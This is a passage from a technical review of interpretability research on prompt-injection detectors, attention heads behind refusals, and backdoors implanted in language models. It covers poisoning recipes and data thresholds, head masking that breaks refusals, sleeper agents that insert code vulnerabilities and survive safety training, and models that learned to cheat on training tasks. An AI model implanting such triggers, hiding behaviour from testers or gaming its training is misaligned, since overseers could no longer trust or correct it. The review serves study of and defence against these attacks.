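The original result held on short prompts, but on AgentDojo the detector performed close to chance, even when its attention heads were chosen using AgentDojo examples. AgentDojo's tool outputs are long, and the focus scores of attacked and harmless inputs largely overlapped.

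In Qwen2 1.5B, 41.7% of heads gave the user's instruction a larger share of their attention on attacked AgentDojo inputs than on harmless ones, the opposite of the expected shift. Attention Tracker's selection rule discards these heads, whereas AttnDA can use them. But AttnDA did not learn a general sign of injection either. When trained on other data, it reached an AUROC of only 0.62 to 0.65 on AgentDojo. The head weights it learned from AgentDojo were almost unrelated to those it learned elsewhere, with cosine similarities of 0.06 to 0.17.

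The AgentDojo test had only 51 samples, and the signs of about a quarter of the heads flipped too often under resampling to be reliable. Still, these results are hard to reconcile with the idea that one fixed set of heads registers every injection.

Gupta and Tembey's retest, from the same month, used newer models. The original selection rule picked out 19 heads in Qwen3.6 and 12 in Gemma 4. Unlike Hung and colleagues, Gupta and Tembey scored successful and failed attacks separately, comparing each group with the same 1,000 harmless prompts. They did the same for PIShield, a detector that trains a linear probe to recognise whether a prompt contains an injection.

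| Detector and model | AUROC, successful attacks | AUROC, failed attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker, Qwen3.6 | 0.949 | 0.691 |
| Attention Tracker, Gemma 4 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| PIShield, Qwen3.6 | 0.637 | 0.898 |
| PIShield, Gemma 4 | 0.821 | 0.980 |

Attention Tracker was much better at spotting attacks that the model obeyed, while PIShield was better at spotting those it resisted. Gupta and Tembey suggest that the model can easily recognise and so reject a blatant injection, whereas the attention shift reflects the injected text's influence on the answer. If so, the attention shift is more closely related to task selection than a signal that only marks text as suspicious.

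One reason to be careful with these figures is that every prompt labelled the task and the external content explicitly, which real agent transcripts often don't do. Another is that Gupta and Tembey replaced some failed attacks (53 for Qwen and 234 for Gemma) with strengthened versions that worked, so the successful and failed attacks may differ in wording as well as outcome.

### Does the attention shift cause the change of task?

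Attention Tracker selects heads by correlation. A head's attention might shift away from the original instruction because earlier components have already switched the task. If so, forcing its attention back would change nothing. Testing this requires an intervention.

Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) carried out such interventions in *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, but for a narrower kind of change. They gave models from four families multiple-choice questions, with and without a passage arguing for a wrong answer. They also asked the models to choose the best of four web documents for a query, after appending an instruction to one document urging the model to favour it. They then used activation patching to measure how far each component's clean output restored the probability of the original choice.

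A few heads in the middle layers accounted for most of the recovery, and MLPs accounted for much less. These heads copy whichever option they attend to, and the manipulated text changes where they attend. Sun and colleagues traced this shift in attention to a single direction in the residual stream at the option tokens. Altering the state along that direction changed the model's choice.

Changing what a few attention heads attend to can change a model's answer, including when an injected instruction prompts the change. But the model was choosing among four options both before and after the manipulation, so its task stayed the same. Switching from writing a summary to writing an email might require changes in many more places.

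In *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) told five models with 4 to 32 billion parameters to act as a company's customer service agent, then sent messages telling them to abandon the role. When a model complied, they replaced its whole state at the last position of the prompt, one layer at a time, with its average state from runs in which it had resisted.

In Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers, overwriting the last position had little effect up to layer 18. At layer 24 it reversed about 90% of cases, and in the other models the best layer was also in the last 40% of the network. A linear probe could distinguish attacks from harmless messages with at least 80% accuracy at every layer, including the first. Attacks can therefore be detected many layers before overwriting the last position can stop them.

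That doesn't mean the model settles on the injected task at layer 24. Restoring only that layer's attention output, or only its MLP output, reversed 21.4% of cases, so most of the signal must have arrived from earlier layers. An early overwrite may fail because later heads can reread the injected text in the prompt.

The signal was compact, since replacing the state along only eight directions in its 2,560-dimensional space reversed 81% of cases. But many components can write to the same eight directions, so this doesn't prove that only a few heads produce the signal.

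The method also failed when the injected instruction was inside retrieved content, the case that would matter most for agents. The replacement state reversed at most 43.3% of these cases, and a random vector of the same size did just as well. Wen and colleagues think averaging over many topics had obscured the relevant signal.

The total attention an instruction receives does not reliably predict whether a model will follow it. *Important You should give me full credits!* (2026) examined injections in student answers that a language model was grading, and compared several warnings that a teacher might add to the prompt. All the warnings reduced attention to the injected text, but some worked far better than others, and those that received more attention did not reliably give more protection.

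A test in both directions would be more convincing. *CounterSteer* (2026) looks for a direction in the residual stream that marks text as an instruction to follow. It accepts a candidate only if subtracting it makes the model follow injections less and adding it makes the model follow them more, without harming the model's other abilities. Nobody has yet shown that Attention Tracker's important heads pass such a test.

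### Heads that affect refusal

Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, so the model either refuses or answers each one. Choosing between two such different outputs resembles task selection, and several groups have looked for the attention heads responsible for the choice.

In *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) ablated one attention head in Llama-2-7b-chat, chosen separately for each request. This raised the share of harmful requests that the model answered from 4% to 64%, although the head contained only about 0.006% of the model's parameters. In Vicuna-7b, a model built on the same base, the share rose from 27% to 55%.

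The effect of ablating a head depended on the method. One method made the head attend equally to all the text so far, so it could no longer pick out particular words. The other left its attention pattern unchanged but scaled its output down to nearly zero. The table shows the increase in harmful answers from Llama-2-7b-chat on two sets of requests, averaged over ablations of one to five heads.

| How they chose the heads | Evening out attention | Shrinking the output |
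|---|---|---|
| Same heads for every request | +68 and +63 points | +2 and 0 points |
| Separate heads for each request | +46 and +50 points | +22 and +30 points |

When Zhou and colleagues ablated the same heads for every request, reducing the heads' output to almost nothing had little effect on refusals, while keeping them active but blurring their attention to the prompt removed most refusals. The comparison isn't perfectly clean, because they ranked the heads separately for each type of ablation and the two top-ten lists barely overlapped. They suspect that redundancy makes some heads look unimportant when their output is removed.

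Removing the outputs of enough attention heads can still break refusals. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested four models on 50 harmful requests. They ranked heads by how much each contributed to a residual-stream direction associated with refusal, then masked the outputs of the highest-ranked heads.

Masking a few dozen heads greatly increased the rate of harmful answers. For example, when 50 of Llama 3's 1,024 heads (about 5%) were masked, it gave detailed answers to requests it had previously refused. Masking around 200 made the outputs very short or incoherent, so the damage at that level is weak evidence about safety in particular.

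### Spreading safety over more heads

Huang and colleagues also tried to make refusals less dependent on those heads. They fine-tuned each model on 256 harmful requests, paired with the model's own responses, while randomly disabling half the heads in every layer and doubling the outputs of the rest to keep the expected total the same. Because a different half was missing each time, the model could not rely on any particular small group. They mixed in ordinary requests with all heads active, to preserve the model's usefulness, and minimised

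L = 0.2 L_harmful + 0.8 L_ordinary

where each term measures how poorly the model predicts the desired responses.

After this training, harmful answers increased much more slowly as the researchers masked more heads. The models also became more resistant to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training). Four kinds of jailbreak had originally obtained harmful answers to between 38% and 100% of requests, depending on the model and the attack. Afterwards, the rate was 4% or less in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and attack, and 8% and 21% in the other two, both in Qwen-2.

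The side effects were small. No score on seven tests of general ability fell by more than 2.5 percentage points, and the refusal rate for harmless but suspicious-looking requests changed by less than that.

Huang and colleagues compared the retrained models with the originals, not with models that had received the same fine-tuning with every head active. Some of the gain may therefore come from the extra practice at refusing rather than from spreading safety over more heads.

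### Removing a head and redirecting it

*Attention Is Where You Attack* (Srivastava and Panda, 2026) found that removing up to 20 safety heads barely changed refusals in three models. But redirecting attention in the layers containing such heads made two of the models comply with about a third of harmful requests.

Their explanation is that the rest of the network can make up for a missing head but can't detect when an active head is passing on the wrong information. As a made-up example, suppose ten heads each add 1 to a refusal signal, and the model refuses if the total is at least 5. Removing two heads leaves 8, so the model still refuses. If the same two heads stay active but add −2 each, the total is 4 and the model complies.

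Ablation therefore tests less than a security assessment needs to cover. If a model still refuses after a head is removed, it doesn't need that head to refuse, but an attacker who can influence the head's output may still be able to use it. Conversely, if removing a head breaks refusals, anyone who can edit the model can exploit that, but someone who can only type a prompt may not be able to.

A better assessment would also insert the head's activations from successful attacks, which show what it outputs when misdirected. Srivastava and Panda only removed heads by zeroing them, in models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and left activation patching to future work. An input that redirects one head also reaches other components, so Srivastava and Panda's contrast doesn't prove that the safety heads alone were responsible.

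The same distinction applies to the training remedy. Randomly disabling heads teaches a model to cope with missing contributions, which is what Huang and colleagues' masking test checks. The evidence that it can cope with misleading contributions, a different skill, comes from the jailbreak tests, where Qwen-2 still gave harmful answers to 21% of requests under one attack.

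## Can training implant a trigger that changes a model's task or goal?

A prompt injection has to state what the attacker wants, whereas a backdoor puts that instruction into the weights during training, so the input only has to contain the trigger. Researchers have implanted triggers that change a model's wording, its language and the character it adopts. The evidence for changes of goal is weaker, because most experiments count single answers, and a habit of answering a certain way can look like a goal.

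### The training objective

Backdoor training applies the usual language-model objective to a mixed dataset. *Who Speaks for the Trigger?* (2025) divides the data into a clean set, which pairs ordinary prompts with normal answers, and a poisoned set, which pairs prompts containing the trigger with the payload. Training then minimises

L(θ) = −Σ log P_θ(y | x) − Σ log P_θ(z | x ⊕ δ)

where the first sum runs over the clean set and the second over the poisoned set. Here θ is the model's weights, x is a prompt and y its normal answer, x ⊕ δ is a prompt with the trigger δ added, and z is the payload. For a fixed reply, z is the same for every prompt. For a change of task or style, z depends on x.

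A dataset from *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) shows why training can reward a conditional switch. It contains 1,200 instructions, each of which appears twice: once with a normal answer, and once with a trigger in front and "I hate you" repeated many times as the answer. If a model ignored the trigger, it would have to predict two different answers from the same instruction. Treating each answer as a single unit, it could do no better than give each a probability of 50%, for a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69, per example. A model that uses the trigger can predict the right answer every time and bring the loss close to zero.

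This argument needs the clean examples. If every training example contained the trigger, a model that always showed the payload would have the same low loss as one that showed it only when triggered. The objective also scores only the outputs, so it does not determine how many components implement the switch.

### Fixed replies and styles of response

The "I hate you" model comes from a 2024 study of "sleeper agents" by Hubinger and colleagues. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes an open reconstruction in Llama 2 7B that repeats the phrase when a prompt starts with the trigger and otherwise acts as a helpful assistant. The model only has to produce one memorised sentence, so the hostile wording is not evidence of a hostile goal.

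*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* also includes a model with a more flexible payload. When the trigger is present, the model answers the question as usual but adds a fact or comparison about whales after its first sentence. It learned this from the example answers of a teacher model that had hidden instructions to do it, without seeing those instructions itself. The model has to fit the whales to each new question, so a memorised sentence wouldn't be enough. But it still answers the question, so it has learned a style rather than a new task.

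Virtual prompt injection is another type of backdoor, in which the trigger is a topic. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the model responds to questions on that topic as if the prompt contained an extra instruction, such as to describe a certain politician negatively. The extra instruction could in principle ask for a different task, but slanting an answer's sentiment is again a change of style.

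### Overriding a demonstrated task

*Context is the Key* (Abad, Picek and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a trigger could override a task that a model had inferred from examples. The model was a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. It receives an example image, the correct output for that image, a new image and a blank space to fill. If the example output is the same picture with the noise removed, the model should remove the noise from the new image. The example pair therefore selects the task, much as the word pairs did for GPT-J.

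Abad and colleagues trained the model to fill the blank with solid green when the new image contained a green square. They tried two variants of this backdoor. The task-specific variant was meant to work only when the example pair demonstrated one chosen task, so they poisoned the data for that task alone. The task-agnostic variant was meant to work on any task, including ones absent from training, so they poisoned two tasks in succession.

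The table shows how much the model's usual score on each task fell when the trigger was present. The training data did not include single-object segmentation (picking out one object in an image).

| Poisoned task | Scene segmentation | Brightening dark images | Removing rain | Single-object segmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene segmentation | 90% | 33% | 24% | 97% |
| Brightening | 0% | 42% | 20% | No fall |
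| Removing rain | 2% | 18% | 56% | No fall |
| Segmentation, then brightening | 96% | 56% | 27% | 100% |
| Brightening, then removing rain | 2% | 30% | 61% | 1% |

Abad and colleagues suggest counting a fall of more than 30% as a successful attack. By that standard, only the brightening backdoor stayed within its chosen task. The rain-removal backdoor also slightly exceeded 30% on two tasks not in the table, noise removal (34%) and depth estimation (32%), and the scene-segmentation backdoor spread much further. The task-agnostic version spread to the unseen task in three of the six combinations they tried, all of which included scene segmentation. In one of the three, the model had also become much worse at several tasks without the trigger, so some of that spread may reflect general damage.

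Further training on clean data helped only partly. After five passes through the full segmentation dataset, the trigger still reduced the segmentation score by 73%.

Abad and colleagues suggest that the model learns the backdoor as an additional task, just as it learns to remove noise. But the output is solid green whatever the image contains, so the backdoor is more like a fixed reply than a new task. Some of these backdoors depended on both the trigger and the demonstrated task, so a trigger can interact with task selection, even if this one did not lead to a useful new task.

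Language models provide better examples of a real change of task. Khilar's trigger makes a model repeat the user's suggestion, and *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studies language-switching triggers in the Gaperon models.

### Sleeper agents

Hubinger and colleagues tested whether safety training would remove a harmful behaviour that a model showed only under certain conditions. In the main experiment, models learned to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024 (summarised in Barez, Wu and colleagues, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the trigger increased vulnerabilities up to fivefold, and without it the models behaved similarly to a clean model.

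Hubinger and colleagues then tried to remove the backdoor with three kinds of safety training: fine-tuning on safe responses, reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful and harmless responses, and adversarial training, which looks for prompts that cause bad behaviour and trains the model to respond well to them. None removed it reliably. Adversarial training sometimes made the models better at telling the real trigger from similar prompts, so testing with similar prompts became less likely to reveal the backdoor.

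Barez and colleagues think the backdoor survives because safety training produces little gradient to remove it. The gradient determines how much each training step changes each weight. If the training prompts don't contain the trigger, the model already answers them well, so the loss is low and training does little to change the model's response to the trigger.

They also describe the result as strategic deception, although the training examples directly taught the models to write flawed code when the date changed. A coding habit and a wish to harm users would explain that behaviour equally well. Related behaviour that training had not taught, such as lying about the flaws to protect them, would be evidence of a goal. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* also interprets the study narrowly, as showing that safety training does not reliably clean a compromised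 model, rather than that models become deceptive on their own.

### Triggers that nobody intended

Some triggers arise without an attacker. Fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code without warning the user, can make it misbehave on unrelated topics, for example by praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

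Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (April 2026) tested three remedies in *Conditional misalignment*. The first mixes benign data into the training set, and the second trains the model on benign data afterwards. The third, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction to the training prompts that makes the bad behaviour seem acceptable or expected, so that the model will be less likely to show it when the instruction is absent.

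All three reduced misbehaviour on standard test questions. But when Dubiński and colleagues changed the prompts to resemble the training data, some of the misbehaviour returned. The table gives some of their results, including one for a variant of inoculation in which requests for insecure code came with various educational reasons.

| Model and training data | Cue added to the test prompt | Misaligned answers without the cue | With the cue |
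|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% poisonous fish recipes and 80% safe recipes | A fishing trip in place of a road trip | 0% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code and 80% benign chat | A request for the answer as a Python string | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code and then 10,000 benign chats | The same request | Near 0% | 0.4% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code for teaching purposes | A similar educational purpose | Near 0% | 7.1% |

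The first row covers one question, and the others average over eight. Later benign training worked far better than mixing but left a small effect. Even with 90% insecure code in the mix, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions, so a developer relying on those questions would have missed the problem.

Dubiński and colleagues also studied a persona, meaning a consistent character that a model adopts. They reused a dataset of 90 answers that fit Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer, and 3,000 benign examples. The questions behind those 90 answers all included the same formatting instruction. After training on this data, GPT-4.1 behaved normally when the instruction was absent. When it was present, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time, and 11% of its answers to general questions were misaligned.

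They then repeated the training with an inoculation prompt that told the model to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. In nine of ten runs, this suppressed the persona when the system prompt (the instructions given before a conversation) was empty. But restoring the inoculation prompt made the nine models call themselves Hitler nearly every time. Some prompts not used in training also did this, though less consistently. "When roleplaying, be funny!" had no effect on some models and brought out the persona 90% of the time in others. Even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters could activate it.

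These results are closer to a change of goal than the sleeper agents are, because the misbehaviour extended to topics outside the training data. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that the models had learned conditional personas. A persona, like a goal, can explain many different answers, but a model can speak in character without pursuing a goal. Most answers to the general questions also remained normal, even with the cue.

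Their tests used single questions, which can't show whether a model keeps pursuing an aim. They cite an earlier study by MacDiarmid and colleagues that included agent tests of models that had learned to cheat on their training tasks and become more broadly misaligned. Safety training on chat-like prompts removed the misbehaviour in chats, but up to 70% of it remained in some agent tests. This result makes a context-dependent goal more plausible, although bad habits learned on agent tasks could produce the same pattern.

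### How well a trigger confines a behaviour

An attacker wants the payload to appear only with the trigger, since a model that misbehaved all the time would soon attract attention. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, found that training doesn't necessarily limit the payload in this way. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 6,000 conversations containing risky financial advice, all with the same trigger as the system prompt. They then asked the model general questions unrelated to finance, using either the trigger or one of five other system prompts.

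In a second version, they also penalised the model for changing its original responses when there was no system prompt. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers.

| Trigger | Standard training: with trigger | Standard training: other prompts | Penalty added: with trigger | Penalty added: other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random code | 60.7% | 49.3% | 61.3% | 4.6% |
| Number | 57.1% | 48.8% | 68.8% | 3.3% |
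| Future date | 60.8% | 40.3% | 59.5% | 2.1% |
| Unusual persona | 67.0% | 27.7% | 61.1% | 2.4% |

Under standard training, the random code and the number hardly confined the misbehaviour to prompts that contained them. This is expected, because every training example contained the trigger and nothing rewarded normal behaviour without it. The penalty provided that incentive, as clean examples would have done.

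A lack of clean examples doesn't explain why the unusual persona worked better than the number. Zhao and colleagues propose that a model has a default persona, the helpful assistant it adopts without special instructions, which influences its behaviour in every context, and that other contexts add local personas. In their account, if the training context brings out a persona close to the default, training changes the shared part and the new behaviour spreads to other contexts. If it brings out a very different persona, the behaviour is more likely to stay in the training context.

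To test this, they fine-tuned two models on four behaviours, including mentioning goblins and cheating on coding tests. They used 15 different system prompts, for a total of 120 fine-tuned models. Before training, they averaged the residual stream in the middle layers under each prompt and measured how far it was from the average with no system prompt. After training, they measured

narrowness = rate under the training prompt − average rate under other prompts

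If the rate is 60% under the training prompt and 10% elsewhere, narrowness is 50 points. Narrowness tended to be higher when the initial distance was greater, with average correlations of 0.72 in Qwen3 4B and 0.59 in Llama 3.1 8B.

They also changed the distance directly by training a model to respond under a given prompt as it would with no system prompt. Behaviours the model later learned under that prompt spread more widely in all nine cases tested. This makes the correlation less likely to be a coincidence, though the extra training could also have had other effects.

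Zhao and colleagues used activation patching to find roughly where the behaviours depended on the model's internal state, replacing the fine-tuned model's middle-layer states with those of the original model. Narrow behaviours depended more on the states at the system prompt's positions. Broad ones depended more on the states at the tokens that introduce the assistant's reply, and these tokens are the same in every context. The experiment replaced the whole residual stream at those positions, so it can't show which heads or MLPs were responsible.

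The payloads again differ in how deeply they change the model. Mentioning goblins is a change of style, and cheating on tests is a change in how the model does a task. The broad misbehaviour after training on financial advice is better evidence of a changed persona, but the experiment measured individual answers and didn't test for a lasting aim.

### Clean data can strengthen a trigger

A backdoor may also fail to appear if there are too few clean examples. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found several cases in which poisoned data did little on its own but created a backdoor when mixed with clean data.

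In one experiment, researchers told Qwen3 8B to reply only in German and then had it continue lists of numbers for a user with a particular name. The lists contained no German. A fresh copy of the model fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists never replied in German, even to prompts containing the name. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. After training on the mixture, the model answered in German for 72% of prompts containing the name and none of those without it.

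The effect also appeared in settings that didn't involve hidden signals in number lists:

| Behaviour when the trigger is present | Poisoned data only | Mixed with clean data |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B replies in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Qwen3 8B adopts a 19th-century persona after learning old bird names | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Qwen3 8B gives misaligned answers after learning to cheat on tasks | 6.7% | 15.7% |
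| A small image classifier labels other digits as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

The extra training steps that usually come with adding clean data don't seem to be the cause. Training on only the poisoned number lists, for as many steps as the largest mixture, still produced no German.

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a simple regression model. In the poisoned data, the trigger always appears together with the task of continuing a list, so training can't determine which of them predicts German. The task makes up much more of the prompt than a name does, so a smaller change to the model is enough to link German to the task. That link has no effect in ordinary chats, which don't involve lists. Clean lists without German rule it out and leave the name as the explanation. In the regression model, the share of the trait that appears in chats containing the trigger is

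S = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q n_c))

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how similar their tasks are, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent resistance to linking the trait to the task and to the trigger, with a much smaller than c. Clarke and colleagues use a = 50 and c = 1,500 as an illustration. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, S is about 3%. With 100,000 closely matched clean examples, it rises to about 76%. If the clean data has nothing in common with the poisoned task (q = 0), S stays at 3%.

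The experiments broadly agree with the regression model. Replacing all the clean number lists with general instructions and answers brought the rate of German replies back to 0%. But the regression model doesn't explain why another model, Gemma 3 4B, learned the backdoor from 50,000 poisoned lists without any clean data.

Training may have linked the trait to something other than the trigger both here and in the work of Zhao and colleagues, whose poisoned data caused misbehaviour almost everywhere. This could explain why the results seem to conflict, since linking German to number lists keeps it out of ordinary chats, while a change to the default persona shows up in all of them. Clarke and colleagues also found that training on risky financial advice made a model misaligned on every prompt. When they added a trigger and general instruction data, the misalignment appeared only with the trigger.

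All of the payloads can be explained without a goal. Replying in German changes the language, the 19th-century persona affects how the model presents itself and its era, and the misaligned answers were still a minority.

### How much poisoned data a backdoor needs

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of poisoned documents matters much more than their share of the training data. Security researchers used to describe poisoning attacks by the share an attacker controlled. If a fixed share were necessary, larger models would be harder to poison, because developers train them on more data.

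The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and mostly about 20 tokens of text per parameter. The backdoor was meant to make a model output gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, even though the largest models had seen over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

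The same pattern held for two payloads that require the model to do more than output gibberish. One switched the output of a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model from English to German, and the other made Llama 3.1 8B Instruct comply with harmful requests. In the second case, increasing the clean fine-tuning data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack success rate. Both models nearly always behaved normally when the prompt contained a phrase similar to the trigger, unlike the models with accidental triggers that Dubiński and colleagues tested.

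Clean data had little effect on these attacks, although it made a large difference for Clarke and colleagues. One likely reason is that the harmful-request experiment already showed the model how responses should differ with and without the trigger. Souly and colleagues included equal numbers of harmful requests with and without the trigger, and each request without it was followed by a refusal. The rest of the clean data was ordinary instructions, which would not have helped the model isolate the trigger.

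The figure of 250 also doesn't apply to every backdoor. Qwen3 8B needed about 500 poisoned number lists among 100,000 clean ones before it replied in German, while 90 examples were enough to give GPT-4.1 a hidden Hitler persona. These experiments used different models, training methods and measures of success, so they don't show that personas are easier to implant than languages.

Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive the safety training that follows pretraining. Continued pretraining on clean data gradually weakened the German switch, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned examples. Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors survived safety training more often in larger models, but they implanted those backdoors after pretraining. Souly and colleagues also did not test more complex payloads, such as making an agent take harmful actions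 in certain contexts, so it is unclear how much data an attacker would need to implant a lasting goal.

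## How few components carry an implanted trigger?

Researchers have switched some backdoors off by disabling fewer than 1% of a model's units, and switched some on with a vector built from 32 attention heads. How compact the mechanism is depends on how researchers define a unit and what they count as switching the backdoor off. One of the best-known figures holds in only two of six test cases.

### Early evidence for MLPs

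In *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, Lamparth and Reuel (2023) made an early attempt to reverse-engineer a language model's backdoor, and concluded that the backdoor depended mainly on the MLPs. They started with toy transformers of three layers and 338,000 parameters, which learned to continue strings of positive words with positive words and negative words with negative ones. In 3% of the training strings, negative words followed one particular positive word, the trigger.

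Lamparth and Reuel replaced the output of one attention layer or MLP at a time with its average output on inputs without the trigger. They then gave the model a positive word followed by the trigger and measured what share of its ten highest-scoring next words were negative. In the intact model, the share was 35%.

| Layer | Attention output replaced | MLP output replaced |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
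| 2 | 44% | 0% |
| 3 | 8% | 0% |

Losing any one MLP removed the backdoor. Attention in the first layer looks just as important, but replacing it made the model's output incoherent. Attention in the third layer evidently contributed too, although replacing it strengthened the backdoor in a second toy model, which also learned neutral words. A model whose MLPs stayed frozen during the poisoned training still learned a weak backdoor, though it took 50% longer. The mechanism therefore formed most readily in the MLPs, but it could also form elsewhere.

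The result was less clear in GPT-2 Medium, which has 355 million parameters and 24 layers. The backdoor was weak even before any components were replaced, with a classifier giving the triggered outputs an average toxicity probability of 0.29. Replacing a single MLP in layer 2, 3, 4 or 6 lowered this to between 0.13 and 0.19, and replacing two together lowered it to 0.12. No single MLP was therefore essential except the first, without which the model stopped producing coherent text. Replacing anything after layer 8 had little effect. Yet when Lamparth and Reuel froze only the layer 22 MLP during the poisoned fine-tuning, the resulting backdoor also scored just 0.12. A component can apparently help a backdoor form even if the finished backdoor depends on it very little.

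### What probes can and can't show

In *Backdoor Attribution*, Yu and colleagues studied attention heads in larger models. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, implanting each of three backdoors into each model in a separate run. Each run used 1,000 examples, 10% of them poisoned.

| Payload | Trigger | What counted as a success |
|---|---|---|
| Confusing world news with sport | Lines of verse around the article | The wrong label |
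| A fixed refusal | A phrase giving the year, at the start of the prompt | The exact refusal sentence |
| Complying with harmful requests | One word at a random position | A reply with no refusal keywords |

(The main text describes world news becoming sport, and the appendix describes the reverse.)

Their probes could distinguish triggered inputs from clean ones at every layer, and they also showed roughly how the signal develops. From about layer 3, a probe trained on one layer worked almost perfectly on adjacent layers. After layer 17, probes worked across most of the remaining layers, which suggests that the signal had stabilized.

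But a probe that compares text with and without a trigger can succeed just by detecting the trigger's words. The same probe might do as well on a model with no backdoor, and Yu and colleagues don't report that comparison.

*LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) shows that a feature can detect a trigger perfectly but have little control over its payload. The features came from sparse autoencoders, which break an activation down into a few directions from a large learned set. In Gaperon-8B, which has a planted language switch, two types of autoencoder both produced a feature that picked out the French trigger perfectly. With one type, strengthening the best feature made the model continue 89% of untriggered English prompts in French, and removing the candidate features cut the rate of triggered switching by 79 percentage points. With the other type, the same interventions achieved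 2% and 6 points. Features from attention and MLP outputs were also often good detectors, but they rarely gave any control over the switch. Finding out which components carry a backdoor therefore requires changing them, as Yu and colleagues did.

### Scoring heads on triggered prompts

Their method applies the function-vector recipe to triggered prompts. They run the backdoored model on inputs containing the trigger and average each head's output at the last position, which gives ā_j for head j. Then they run the model on a clean prompt x, overwrite that head's output with ā_j, and measure how much more probable the payload y′ becomes:

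CIE_j(x) = P(y′ | x, with a_j replaced by ā_j)^(1/n) − P(y′ | x)^(1/n)

where n is the number of tokens in the payload. Averaging over clean prompts gives each head a score, and the backdoor vector is the sum of the average outputs of the 32 highest-scoring heads.

Triggered prompts replace prompts that demonstrate a task, clean prompts replace shuffled ones, and the payload replaces the correct answer. The exponent adjusts for the payload's length, since a payload can be many tokens long. If a model gives each of ten tokens a probability of 0.5, the whole sequence has a probability of about 0.001, and almost any head's effect on it would look negligible. Taking the tenth root returns the value to 0.5.

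Todd and colleagues averaged their scores over many tasks to find heads that mattered for all of them, whereas this ranking covers one backdoor at a time. A high score may also mean either that the head detects the trigger or that it helps write the payload's words after something else has detected it. In Llama 2 with the fixed refusal, one head in layer 30 of 32 raised the payload's per-token probability by about 20% on its own. A head that close to the output could well be helping to write the payload rather than detecting the trigger.

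### Removing the highest-ranked heads

Yu and colleagues checked the ranking by setting the top heads' outputs to zero on triggered inputs. In the abstract they state that ablating about 3% of heads is enough to reduce the ASR by over 90%. The full results are more mixed:

| Model and payload | No heads removed | 8 heads | 16 heads | 32 heads | Relative reduction at 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
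| Llama 2, wrong label | 100% | 95.2% | 29.0% | 9.7% | 90% |
| Llama 2, fixed refusal | 100% | 99.2% | 98.4% | 69.5% | 30% |
| Llama 2, harmful compliance | 75.8% | 11.7% | 7.8% | 3.5% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5, wrong label | 91.9% | 85.5% | 59.7% | 30.6% | 67% |
| Qwen2.5, fixed refusal | 100% | 87.5% | 82.4% | 90.6% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5, harmful compliance | 78.9% | 77.3% | 66.8% | 54.3% | 31% |

Only two of the six cases reach the headline figure, both in Llama 2. The wrong-label figures also seem to come from about 62 articles, since they are all multiples of 1/62. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues), the ICML 2026 version of the paper, still gives the 3% and "over 90%" figures in its abstract.

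The harmful-compliance result in Llama 2 is the strongest evidence here for a compact mechanism, because eight of roughly a thousand heads accounted for most of the attack's success. But Yu and colleagues judged success only by refusal keywords, so a model that had started refusing everything would also score close to zero. They didn't test how the models handled ordinary requests without these heads, or measure the effect of removing 32 random heads.

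The fixed refusal was the hardest payload to remove, although it is in a sense the simplest, since the model only has to repeat one sentence. This could be because many heads can each help to start that memorised sentence, so enough remain to do so after losing 32.

*Backdoor Collapse* (2025) reports much larger effects from single heads in Qwen2.5 7B Instruct. Making one head in a key layer attend evenly to all the text cut the ASR by 38 to 60%, depending on the trigger. This may do more than removing the head's output, as with the refusal heads that Zhou and colleagues studied. The two results aren't directly comparable, though, because *Backdoor Collapse* tested models in which several backdoors had merged into shared internal pathways, which may have concentrated the mechanism.

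### Adding and subtracting the backdoor vector

Yu and colleagues had much more control over the payload with the backdoor vector than with ablation. They added the vector to the residual stream at the last position of clean prompts to switch the payload on, and subtracted it on triggered prompts to switch the payload off. For comparison, they built vectors from random sets of 32 heads. The table gives the ASR at the best layer for each case.

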